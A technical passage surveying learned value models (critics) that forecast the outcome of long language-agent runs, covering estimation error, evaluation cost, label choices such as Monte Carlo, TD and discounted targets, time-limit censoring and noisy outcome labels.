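# Learned value models for evaluating long-horizon agent episodes

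## Long agent episodes and what a value estimate is

A value model is a trained model that predicts, from any point in an agent's attempt at a task, how the attempt will end. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving rewards, where such a model is usually called a critic. Here, an agent is a language model together with its scaffold, the program that supplies prompts and tools and runs the loop in which the model acts. These agents now spend hundreds of steps on a single task. Running one on a full test set can take hours per task and cost thousands of dollars, so a model that could accurately forecast the outcome from half a run would be useful.

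### Episodes, prefixes and policies

An episode (also a run, or a rollout) is one complete attempt at a task. The agent receives an observation, such as the task description or the output of a command, takes an action, receives the next observation, and carries on until it stops or reaches a limit. A grader then assigns the outcome. The record of the episode is its trajectory:

o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, a_{H−1}, o_H, and then z

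Here o is an observation, a is an action, H is the number of steps (the horizon), and z is the outcome, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Writers also use "horizon" for the number of steps remaining.

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a coding run in which the agent had to repair a function that returned file paths with backslashes, although its documentation specified forward slashes. By step 20 the agent had written a script that reproduced the bug. It changed one line of the source code at step 23 and spent the remaining 22 steps testing, without changing the source again. The repair passed.

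A prefix is the part of a trajectory up to a given step. A policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, that the agent uses to pick its next action based on the prefix. A language agent's policy depends on the model, the sampling settings and the scaffold, so changing the system prompt is, strictly speaking, a change of policy.

Reinforcement learning theory works with states rather than prefixes. Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, require a state to include everything about the past interaction that makes a difference to the future. A prefix comes close, since it holds everything the agent has seen and done, but it can leave out facts about the environment, such as a bug in a file the agent has not opened. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the environment as only partly observable and conditions on the whole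 interaction history. The chance of success given that history is still well defined, as an average over everything the history does not determine.

### Value and action value

The return is the sum of the rewards from some step to the end of the episode. The value of a state s, written V(s), is the expected return if a given policy continues from s. When the only reward is 1 for a pass at the end, this reduces to a probability:

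V(s) = P(success | s, policy)

The action value fixes the next action first and leaves everything after it to the policy:

Q(s, a) = P(success | s, a, policy)

V(s) is then the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy might take, weighted by how likely it is to take them.

A case from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) illustrates the two quantities. The model Qwen3-32B ran twice on the same bug in Django, a web framework, at temperature 0, which should make a model always pick the most likely next token (a word or a piece of one). The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then differed in the wording of a phrase. One run searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

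Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent makes the broad search a quarter of the time at the shared prefix, and that Q is 0.7 for the broad search and 0.3 for the narrow one. Then V = 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4. *TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) uses a second way to find Q when assigning credit to single decisions. By Bayes' rule, Q(s, a)/V(s) equals the action's frequency among successful continuations divided by its frequency among all continuations. Here the ratio is 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, so broad searches should open about 44% of the successful continuations, compared with 25% of all continuations.

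The Django runs also show why one outcome is weak evidence of whether a value estimate is right. The runs had the same prefix, and so the same value, until they diverged, but their outcomes were opposite. An estimate of 0.4 would have been compatible with either outcome. Checking it requires restarting the agent from that prefix many times, or pooling many prefixes with similar estimates, and counting how often the agent succeeds.

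A value also depends on the policy. If a better agent took over a half-finished run, V would be higher for the same prefix. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) contrasts a critic with a reward model, which is fixed and scores finished output. A critic estimates what the current policy will go on to achieve, so it has to keep learning as that policy changes. Mukherjee and colleagues similarly hold the policy fixed during each round of data collection so that all their success probabilities refer to continuations under that policy.

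Even an agent that has already made the correct edit may have a value below 1, because it may later spoil its work. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) graded agents every 30 minutes during three-hour runs and found 65 runs whose final score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes.

The benchmark gives partial credit, and a value fitted to partial credit is an expected score, which can be very different from the probability of passing. On its 30 tasks that require an agent to reconstruct a program from its observed behaviour, the average was 0.221 under pass/fail grading and 0.653 with partial credit. Discounting, the common practice of shrinking later rewards by a constant factor per step, also makes value differ from the probability of passing. With a factor of 0.99, a certain success 100 steps away has a value of about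 0.37. Liu and colleagues train one output for the discounted return and a separate one for the probability of success. Unless stated otherwise, value here means the undiscounted probability of a pass.

The average true value over all runs stays the same from step to step, even though the values of individual runs rise and fall. If an agent passes 40% of its tasks, the true values of its starting prefixes average 0.4. The values of the prefixes it has reached by step 50 also average 0.4, if runs that have already ended are counted at their actual outcome.

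### Direct evaluation and its error

The plain way to learn an agent's success rate is direct evaluation: run it to the end of each episode, score the real outcomes and take the mean. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, an average over random samples. It is unbiased however odd the agent's behaviour, as long as the grader is right. For pass/fail outcomes its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, follows a formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting beside every score:

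standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the success rate and n the number of independent runs.

Suppose a coding agent has a true success rate of 40%, and an evaluator runs it once on each of 200 tasks drawn at random from a large pool. The standard error of the measured success rate is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval is roughly 33% to 47%. Because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, halving it takes 800 runs. If each run can take up to 100 steps, that means up to 80,000 agent steps instead of 20,000.

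Comparing two agents is even harder. If a change to the prompt raises the success rate from 40% to 45%, and each version gets 200 independent runs, the standard error of the difference is about 4.9 percentage points, almost as large as the improvement. Detecting an improvement of this size 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 1,500 runs of each version.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. Five runs on each of 40 tasks also make 200 runs, but outcomes on the same task tend to be similar. In the extreme case, where the agent solves each task either every time or never, the repeats add no information and the standard error is that of 40 runs, 7.7 points. Miller found that on two popular language-model benchmarks, standard errors that account for this grouping could be more than three times as large as those that ignore it.

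Real agents are some way from that extreme. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues graded by automated tests, for a total of 60,000 runs. Each combination's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across its ten passes, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. One of their agents, DeepSWE-preview in the scaffold R2E-Gym, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. Five attempts therefore gave a mix of passes and failures on about 37% of the tasks, so the value at the first step of those tasks was well away from both 0 and 1.

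For that agent, the formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points on 500 tasks, while the scores of the ten passes had a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard deviation reflects only the randomness of the runs, because all ten passes used the same tasks, whereas the standard error also includes variation from the choice of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, even with the tasks fixed, detecting a gain of two points takes about nine passes per agent, and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36.

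### What the runs cost

Shi and colleagues took the price of a single pass from the OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard that records the cost of running recent models in the OpenHands scaffold. The prices are in US dollars and date from June 2026.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 500 | 715 | 760 | 935 |
| SWT-bench (writing tests for bugs) | 500 | 735 | 460 | 810 |
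| Commit0 (writing whole libraries) | 54 | 674 | 300 | 64 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 165 | 1,305 | 122 | 297 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (issues with images) | 517 | 2,270 | 1,453 | 641 |

GPT-5.5 costs about $1.50 per task on SWE-bench Verified, so the running example is affordable at $300 for 200 runs or $1,200 for 800. Nine passes over the full benchmark would cost $6,840 per agent, and 36 passes would cost about $27,000. A team that tunes an agent has to pay for new runs after each change.

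Longer tasks cost far more. The 77 tasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 took an average of 262.5 model calls and 94 minutes of model time each, and Li and colleagues estimate that running all 77 once costs between $285 and $30,581, depending on the model. At the average of $48 per task, 800 runs would cost nearly $39,000. With GPT-6 Astra, the best and most expensive model, they would cost about $318,000.

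Much of this money goes on the late part of long runs, because the scaffold sends the model the whole history again at each step. If every step adds the same amount of text, the model reads about twice as much at step 80 as at step 40, and the second half of a 100-step run accounts for three quarters of all the text it reads. Li and colleagues found that the third hour of their runs accounted for 51% of the spending and the first hour for 18%. They ignored the discounts that providers give for repeated text, so the real difference is smaller. Depending on the model, 83% to 99% of the spending went to tasks that the model never solved.

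Evaluators have mostly responded by running each agent only once on each task. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Ndzomga (2026) notes in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* that this paid for only one pass per combination of model and scaffold. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, also uses one run per model, following the earlier OSWorld. The paper suggests that OSWorld used single runs because a pass could cost thousands of dollars, and because an average over more than 300 tasks should vary little between passes. A single run is reasonable for distinguishing agents whose scores differ by ten points, but the results on SWE-bench Verified, which has more tasks, suggest that it is not enough when they differ by two or three.

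### What a value model might take over

In principle, one could also estimate values directly by restarting the agent from each prefix. In the running example, 25 restarts from one prefix would estimate a value near 0.4 with a standard error of about 0.1. But 200 runs of up to 100 steps contain as many as 20,000 prefixes, so 25 restarts from each could take half a million more runs. A value model learns from existing runs and generalizes to prefixes nobody has restarted from. Some training methods use only final outcomes as labels, while others, such as temporal-difference learning, also use the model's own estimates for later prefixes.

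With such a model, an evaluator might score a run before it ends. If the estimate at step 50 is close to 0 or 1, the evaluator could stop the agent and record the forecast as the result. Picking the right runs to stop is difficult. If Li and colleagues had cut off every run after two hours, they would have saved about half their spending but lost 21% of the successes. Shi and colleagues, who built a predictor for early stopping, recommend using it during development but still want published scores to come from completed runs.

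A value model can also be used to rank finished runs. For example, an agent may make five attempts at a task that has no automatic test, and the model's scores can be used to choose which one to keep. The model doesn't need to forecast how a run will end, but it must estimate whether each attempt succeeded. For DeepSWE-preview, a perfect ranker would have raised the share of tasks solved from 34.4% to 52.9%.

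The most ambitious use of a value model is to estimate a changed agent's performance from the old agent's runs, without running the changed agent at all. But the stored outcomes reflect the old agent's policy, and the changed agent may soon reach prefixes that the old one never produced.

A value model can also make direct evaluation less noisy. The evaluator still runs the agent to the end and uses the estimates only to subtract predictable luck, such as drawing an easy set of tasks. If this halved the variance in the running example, 400 runs would give the same precision as 800 without the correction.

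Only the last of these uses keeps the real outcome of every run it scores. The others replace the outcome with the estimate for some or all runs, so an error in the estimate directly affects the result. The question is which of these uses a value model can serve reliably without the real outcome, and which still require running the agent to the end.

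## What the value model is trained to predict

To train a value model, a developer cuts stored runs into prefixes and gives each prefix a numerical label. The label stands in for the prefix's true value, which nobody knows. The model learns to output roughly the average label of similar prefixes, so the meaning of its output depends on which label the developer chose. With some labels this average is the probability of a pass, but other common labels produce a number between 0 and 1 that can be mistaken for a probability.

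### Monte Carlo labels

The simplest label is the run's final outcome. If a 60-step run passed, every prefix gets the label 1. If it failed, every prefix gets 0, including those from before anything went wrong. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a Monte Carlo target. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) uses it to train a critic for a model that learns when to call tools. The critic's input is the history at each boundary between segments of a run, and its label is the final reward. The paper's reasons for choosing this label are that it is unbiased and that a pass/fail reward limits its variance. A 0-or-1 label with mean V has variance V(1 − V), which never exceeds 0.25.

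A prefix with a value of 0.4 gets the label 1 from 40% of its continuations and 0 from the rest. The usual training loss for such labels is binary cross-entropy, where z is again the outcome:

loss = −z log V(s) − (1 − z) log(1 − V(s))

The average loss over many continuations of that prefix is −0.4 log V − 0.6 log(1 − V), which is smallest at V = 0.4. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) proves more generally for language-model reasoning that minimizing cross-entropy with the same label on every prefix recovers the probability of success, provided the model can represent the true value function. Average squared error is smallest at the same value but penalizes confident mistakes less. When a run passes, an estimate of 0.01 has almost seven times the loss of an estimate of 0.5 under cross-entropy, and about four times the loss under squared error.

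Cross-entropy also works when episodes can earn partial credit. The developer divides the range of possible scores into bins, the model predicts a probability for each bin, and the value is the average of the bin centres weighted by those probabilities. *Start Classifying* (2026) applies this method to critics for language models. If the only outcomes are pass and fail, two bins are enough and the method reduces to the formula above.

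Many critics end in a linear layer, so they can predict an impossible probability such as 1.3. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) trained a language model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so that any failure to learn would point to a fault in the training method. With an unbounded critic, predictions left the range from 0 to 1 and training became unstable. Passing the output through a function that keeps it within that range fixed the problem.

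The average also depends on which agents produced the training runs. In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) trained a critic on 80,000 coding runs from successive versions of an agent. A critic that cannot tell the versions apart would learn a blend of their success rates, so they put an identifier for the agent version in the prompt to let the critic estimate a separate value for each. For GPT-4o, which had produced none of the runs, they used a new identifier, so nothing in the data tied the critic's estimates to GPT-4o's success rate.

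Where an environment allows restarts, a developer can run the agent several times from the same prefix and combine the outcomes into one less noisy label. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao et al., 2025) describes a common rule that sets the label to 1 if any of the restarts succeeds. A model trained on such labels estimates the chance of at least one success in several tries. If each run from the prefix has a 0.4 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five restarts is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 0.92. Using the fraction of restarts that succeed as the label would keep the average at 0.4.

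### How much each run should count

A 100-step run supplies five times as many prefixes as a 20-step run, and every prefix of a run has the same label. If all prefixes count equally, long runs dominate the training loss, and for many agents the long runs are mostly failures. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that on SWE-bench Verified, failed runs were 82.5% longer than successful ones for the OpenHands agent and 18.5% longer for SWE-agent, another coding scaffold.

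Suppose an agent passes 40% of the time, and its successful runs take 40 steps while its failed runs take 73. Failed runs are then 60% of all runs but account for 73% of the prefixes. The same imbalance arises when developers train the agent itself. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) reports that weighting by length turned the overall credit for tool use from positive to negative in 73.6% of training batches.

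The usual correction is to average the loss within each run first and then across runs, as *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) does for agent training. With N runs, where run i has Hᵢ steps, this gives:

loss = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Hᵢ) Σₜ loss(sᵢ,ₜ , zᵢ)

Every run now carries the same weight, so a few very long failures cannot dominate the loss. But this weighting can bias a value model's estimates, because 1/H depends on the run's final length, which is not known during the run and is related to the outcome. In the example, if the model cannot tell the starting prefixes apart, successes enter the loss with weight 0.4/40 and failures with weight 0.6/73. The loss is then smallest at an estimate of 0.55, although the true value is 0.4. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) describes a similar distortion in control tasks where failure ends a run early. In those tasks, short runs get too much weight, and many of them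 are close to failure.

A weight that depends only on the prefix avoids this distortion. For instance, if the loss at step t has weight 1/t, a 73-step run counts only about 14% more than a 40-step run, and the best estimate for the starting prefixes is still 0.4. Evaluators who need probabilities should either use such a weight or recalibrate the model on unweighted runs afterwards. The distortion may do little harm when the model is used to rank prefixes.

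Weighting does not stop a model from using the number of steps so far as evidence. This is legitimate for a forecast, since an agent still searching at step 90 may be in trouble. But step count can mislead, because hard tasks produce both long runs and failures, while on a given task the extra steps may be useful checks. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites a study of 9,374 runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção in which the link between length and failure reversed after they controlled for task difficulty.

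The pattern does more damage when a developer uses changes in value to judge individual actions. *CaPtain* (2026) trains robot agents that act by writing code. Adding counts of the agent's past calls to the critic's input raised its AUROC on early states from 0.773 to 0.862. (AUROC is the chance that a random success scores above a random failure, and guessing gives 0.5.) But the counts also tracked how far the episode had run, so the critic's value dropped after actions that only looked at the scene.

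### Labels built from later estimates

Monte Carlo labels are noisy because everything that happens after a prefix, including plain luck, affects the label. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, replaces the eventual outcome with the model's own estimate a little later in the run. In its one-step form, the label for a prefix is:

label = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁)

Here rₜ is the reward for the step and γ is the discount factor. If the only reward is the final pass or fail and γ = 1, the label is the estimate at the next prefix, except at the last step, where it is the real outcome. The TD residual is this label minus the current estimate. Each update moves the estimate part of the way towards the label. If the estimate is 0.40 now and 0.55 one step later, an update with a step size of 0.1 raises the earlier estimate to 0.415.

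Using an estimate as a label is called bootstrapping. It can work because the true value after a step equals, on average, the true value before it. In the Django example from the previous section, the agent makes a broad search a quarter of the time and a narrow one otherwise. A model that already estimates the later values correctly gives one-step labels of 0.7 after a broad search and 0.3 after a narrow one. These labels average 0.4, as the Monte Carlo labels do, but their variance is 0.03 rather than 0.24, so one TD label is about as informative as eight Monte Carlo labels.

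If the model is 0.1 too high at both later prefixes, the labels become 0.8 and 0.4, and their average is 0.5. More data from this prefix will not lower that average, but correcting the later estimates will. TD labels therefore have less variance than Monte Carlo labels but may be biased, whereas Monte Carlo labels have the right average. This bias can also build up over a long episode.

Intermediate methods wait longer before they use an estimate. The n-step target adds up the real rewards from the next n steps and then takes the estimate:

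Gₜ:ₜ₊ₙ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

With n = 1 this is the one-step target. If n reaches the end of the run, no estimate remains and it is the Monte Carlo target. TD(λ), which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, avoids picking a single n by averaging over all of them. With m steps left in the run, the formula in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) amounts to:

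label = (1 − λ) Σₙ λⁿ⁻¹ Gₜ:ₜ₊ₙ + λᵐ⁻¹ Gₜ:ₜ₊ₘ, where n runs from 1 to m − 1

Setting λ = 0 gives one-step TD, and λ = 1 gives Monte Carlo. In an undiscounted pass/fail run, the label for a prefix m steps before the end gives the real outcome a weight of λᵐ⁻¹ and the model's own estimates the rest. Fifty steps before the end, the outcome's weight is 0.61 with λ = 0.99 and 0.08 with λ = 0.95. With λ = 0.7 it is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, so information about the outcome reaches early prefixes only through a long chain of estimates.

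Zainullina and colleagues nevertheless got their best results with λ = 0.7. Their critic scored four candidate actions at each step, and the agent took the highest-scoring one. The agent solved more issues with critics trained at this setting than with critics trained on Monte Carlo or one-step TD targets. Xi and colleagues also favour TD labels, which they found more sample-efficient in shopping, navigation and crafting tasks than labels from repeated restarts.

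Qi and colleagues, however, found that Monte Carlo labels gave steadier training and faster improvement than labels that mixed in the critic's own recent estimates (λ = 0.99). The critic explained nearly all the variance in the mixed labels because they contained those estimates, but the language model's training remained unstable. A good fit to such labels is therefore no evidence of accuracy, and a developer has to compare the critic's estimates with real outcomes.

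The safe range for λ seems to depend on the environment. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) studies a control problem in which the critic does not observe all the relevant information. The harm from bootstrapping hardly changed as λ rose to 0.95, then disappeared by 0.99. The paper concludes that whether any value of λ is safe depends on how far ahead the target extends compared with how long the past keeps affecting the environment.

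What each experiment measured helps reconcile these findings. To choose among four actions, a critic only needs to rank them correctly, so an error that raises all four scores equally does no harm. But if an evaluator averages the scores to estimate a success rate, the same error biases the estimate. Monte Carlo labels are the better default for evaluation, and a developer who uses bootstrapped labels instead should show that they improve agreement with outcomes on runs kept out of training.

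Some value models learn without any outcomes. *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (Mendes and Ritter, 2025) starts from a language model's own estimates of the value of web pages in a shopping task. The label for each state is the highest estimate among its possible next states, times a discount factor. Search succeeded on 36.6% of 500 test tasks when guided by the trained model, compared with 26.4% when guided by the untrained model. Training improved the ranking of states, but the method doesn't tie the scores to a success rate. Using the highest estimate also makes the label the value for an agent that always makes the best available choice, whereas V is the value for the agent as it actually behaves.

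### Discounted labels and the OpenHands critic

In April 2025 the developers of OpenHands released a critic for coding runs. Wang (2025), in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, explains how they trained it. They ran the agent on software issues, scored the finished code with unit tests, and gave the last step a label of 1 if all tests passed and 0 otherwise. They then worked backwards, multiplying the label by 0.99 at each step:

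rₜ = 0.99 × rₜ₊₁

A 32-billion-parameter language model with a numeric output layer learned to predict these labels. The labels are discounted Monte Carlo targets, although Wang calls the method temporal-difference learning. The stated rule computes each label from the real outcome and the number of steps remaining, without using a learned estimate.

The discount changes what the score means, because the labels of successful runs then depend on the distance to the end, while failed runs are labeled 0 throughout. The table also shows the labels for *Seer* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which uses a value model with a discount factor of 0.95 to guide research agents.

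| Steps before a successful end | Undiscounted | Factor 0.99 (OpenHands) | Factor 0.95 (Seer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.006 |

A score of 0.37 from the OpenHands critic could mean a certain success 100 steps away or a 41% chance of success in ten steps. An evaluator can't tell which from the score alone. Stopping every run that scored below 0.4 would therefore discard good runs only because they had many steps left. Averaging the scores at step 20 would underestimate the success rate even if the critic were perfect.

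The problem is more severe in Seer, where a success 100 steps away has almost the same label as a failure. Zhou and colleagues describe its output as a ranking by outcome and closeness to completion, not as a calibrated probability. A preference for short routes may suit their purpose, which is to choose an agent's next action, but Zainullina and colleagues found a drawback even for that use. When they varied the discount factor, the agent solved more issues as the factor approached 1, and its runs became longer. After reading the runs, they concluded that the higher discount factor kept the agent from skipping steps that have no immediate reward, such as reproducing the bug or testing the repair.

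Discounting is least harmful when the critic compares finished runs, because the label at the last step is pass or fail. OpenHands used its critic this way on SWE-bench Verified, where its agent solved 60.6% of issues with one attempt and 66.4% when the critic chose among five, the best published result at the time. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) describes a newer critic that learns from how much of an agent's code survives in the final merged change, so its score has yet another meaning.

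### Runs that hit the time limit

A run that stops at its step limit ends before its outcome is known. The agent may have been stuck, or it may have been two steps from a correct answer. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Recording it as a failure makes the value model underestimate what the agent could do with more time, an error known as truncation bias.

Whether a run that reaches the limit without passing should be labeled 0 depends on what the evaluator wants to predict. If the evaluator wants the chance of a pass within 100 steps, 0 is the correct label for a run that has not passed by step 100. The value model then needs the number of remaining steps as an input, because the same 90-step prefix has different values under limits of 100 and 200 steps. If the evaluator wants to know whether the agent would eventually succeed, or how it would do under a larger limit, the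 label 0 is a guess. A two-hour cut-off in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench would have mislabeled 21% of the successful runs.

For the case where the limit is not part of the task, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proposed to keep bootstrapping at the cut-off. The target for the final step of a run becomes:

label = r + γ × I × V(next state)

where I is 0 if the run truly ended and 1 if it only ran out of time. A run that stops at the limit with an estimated value of 0.3 thus passes on 0.3 where it would otherwise pass on 0. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found significant improvements from this change when training simulated walking robots, especially for the two robots that reached the time limit most readily. The price is that the label now relies on the estimate at the cut-off, where there may be little data about what happens next.

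Developers of language agents often remove runs that time out. Zhou and colleagues trained only on runs that submitted an answer, and *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) excludes extremely long failed runs from agent training because the cause of failure could be anywhere in the run. Removing these runs biases the value estimates upwards. Suppose that of 100 runs, 40 pass, 40 fail and 20 time out, and 5 of those 20 would have passed with more time. The eventual success rate is 45%, but counting time-outs as failures gives 40% and dropping them gives 50%. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that agents in over-long coding runs were often repeating themselves in a loop, so dropping those runs removed examples of that failure. A value model trained on the remaining runs would get little training signal to give a looping agent a low score.

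A newer remedy comes from robotics. Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, treat evaluation as a liveness problem, which asks whether a system ever reaches a given set of states. Their scale runs from −1 for a completed task to 1 for a task that the robot will never complete. The value of a state s followed by s′ is:

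V(s) = (1 − γ) + γ × min{ l(s), V(s′) }

where l(s) is −1 at the goal and 1 everywhere else. Working back from a success, a state k steps before the goal gets the value 1 − 2γᵏ. This is the discounted label again in different units, since (1 − V)/2 equals γᵏ. Up to this point, every state in a timed-out run has the value 1.

In the second stage, the method first learns values from the successful runs alone, then substitutes them for l(s) and applies the formula to all runs. Suppose a robot grips a bowl at step 30 of a run that later times out, and that in successful runs a similar grip came 20 steps before the goal. The formula takes the minimum, which is the better of the two values, and passes it back to steps 29, 28 and so on. Only runs that never resemble a successful one keep the value 1 throughout.

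The experiments covered two simulated tasks, picking up a bowl and fitting a square nut onto a peg, and one with a real robot under human control, folding a cloth. The training sets had 150 to 200 runs, half of which timed out after 200 to 300 steps. One measure was the share of moments in successful stretches at which the model correctly predicted how long the robot would take to reach the goal. The new method scored best on all three tasks, ahead of one-step TD and Monte Carlo. On cloth folding, it scored more than twice as high as the runner-up, the same method without the second stage.

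The opposite measure was the share of moments in timed-out runs at which the model predicted no success within the usual time. The method consistently scored worst on this measure, though by a small margin. A model that always predicted success would score perfectly on the first measure and zero on the second, so some of the method's gain on the first comes from predicting success too often. Its average across the two measures was still significantly better on every task. The method helped least on the nut-and-peg task, where the robot could not recover from a drop and a timed-out run could look just like a successful one until it went wrong.

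Neither measure shows how many timed-out runs would have succeeded with more time, which requires letting some of them continue. It is also unclear how well the approach would work for language agents, because it relies on different runs passing through similar-looking states, and a language agent's prefix contains its whole history. The value model would have to recognize, for example, that two long and different histories have led to the same half-finished repair.

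### Success or progress, prefix or whole run

All the labels so far describe how a run will end, though some also include its length. A model can also be used to judge whether a particular action helped, with access to what happened afterwards. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, compared these options using ready-made decision models, which return a choice or a score between 0 and 1 instead of text. They did not train these models on the agent's runs, so the study isolates the effect of the question and the context.

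The main tests used ALFWorld, a text-based household environment with tasks such as putting a heated mug on a table. For every action in a recorded run, a decision model called JEV either predicted whether the task would succeed after that action or assessed whether the action had helped achieve the goal. Its input was either the run up to that action or the whole run, with the recorded result hidden.

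In 462 runs, the team marked the actions that completed a subgoal and the actions that changed nothing. When JEV was given the whole run and asked about success, it scored the useful actions only 0.05 higher than the useless ones within a run. When it was asked about progress, the gap was 0.36. In one run, the agent put a mug in the cabinet before heating it, then took it out again and used the microwave. Given only the prefix, JEV scored the premature placement at 0.79 and opening the microwave at 0.20. Given the whole run, it scored opening the microwave at 0.76.

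The team then used each kind of score as an extra training signal for a small language-model agent. The table gives the trained agents' success rates in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Question to the judge | What the judge sees | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (outcome rewards only) | – | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Will the task succeed? | Prefix | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Did this action help? | Prefix | 78.3% | 66.6% |
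| Will the task succeed? | Whole run | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Did this action help? | Whole run | 82.9% | 71.4% |

Asking about progress with the whole run visible worked best in both environments. The evidence that asking about success hurts performance is weaker. The drop from 72.8% to 69.3% is smaller than the reported spread of the baseline, which came from another paper, and scores from the success question improved performance in WebShop. No episode was longer than 30 actions, so the ranking may not hold for coding runs of several hundred steps.

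The judge with the best training results reads the rest of the run, so it does not estimate V(s), which is an average over everything that might happen after s. Its answer to the question about success should be close to 0 or 1 and the same at every step, which explains the gap of only 0.05. In effect, it reconstructs the Monte Carlo label. That could be useful for labelling runs that have no automatic test, but it does not measure the agent's chances at step 20. The progress score is even further from a probability. It grades an action by how things turned out, so averaging it over runs does not give a success rate, and it cannot be computed until the run ends.

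A value model may use some information that the agent lacks. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for a critic used as a training baseline: the extra information is independent of the agent's next action, given the history so far. A reference solution and other attempts at the same task meet this condition. Later steps, rewards or feedback from the same run do not, because the action may have influenced them. For an evaluator, a reference solution has the further advantage of being fixed by the task. As Qi and colleagues point out, it therefore leaves the true value unchanged and only makes that value easier to estimate.

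An action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), also measures progress, without looking ahead. It is how much the action changes the chance of success. In the Django example, the broad search has an advantage of 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 and the narrow search −0.1. Xi and colleagues train for this directly, with a second loss term that compares the step-to-step change in the model's estimate with the change in the labels. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which studied the reasoning steps of language models, found that critics could learn which steps mattered for correctness by predicting the value of each prefix and taking differences. Critics trained to predict each step's advantage directly did not learn this.

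## Where outcome labels come from and what they miss

Discounting and time limits change what a label means, but the recorded outcome can also be wrong. A value model can at best learn to predict what was recorded. If a coding agent's broken repair passes the tests, the run gets the label 1, and a perfectly trained model will give similar runs a value close to 1.

Let c be 1 if the agent really did the task, and let z be the label. A false positive is a wrong result with a passing label, and a false negative is a correct result with a failing one. If wrong results pass with probability α and correct results fail with probability β, a fully trained model outputs:

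P(z = 1 | s) = (1 − β) × P(c = 1 | s) + α × P(c = 0 | s)

Suppose 10% of failures are labeled as successes (α = 0.1) and 20% of successes are labeled as failures (β = 0.2). A prefix with a 0.4 chance of real success then gets an estimate of 0.38, which is close. But a certain failure gets 0.1 and a certain success gets only 0.8, so an average over many runs can look right while estimates for individual runs are off by as much as 0.2.

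### Tests, ratings, merges and surviving code

Most coding benchmarks label outcomes with unit tests. SWE-bench and its successors take each task from a public code repository, along with the tests that developers wrote for the real fix, and hide those tests from the agent. Some tests must go from failing to passing, while others check that the fix has not broken anything else. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) points out that everyday work rarely comes with such tests, so developers must rely on signals from users and reviewers. The shares in the table for ratings, merges and survival up to the merge come from OpenHands users.

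| Label | How developers collect it | Share of work with a label | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Run hidden tests on the final code | All, where tests exist | When the tests finish |
| Human rating | Ask the user for one to five stars | About 5% | Right after the work, if at all |
| Merge | Check whether the project accepted the change | 6% | When reviewers decide |
| Survival up to the merge | Count the agent's lines left in the accepted change | 4% | At the merge |
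| Survival after the merge | Follow the lines through later edits | Merged code only | Days to months later |

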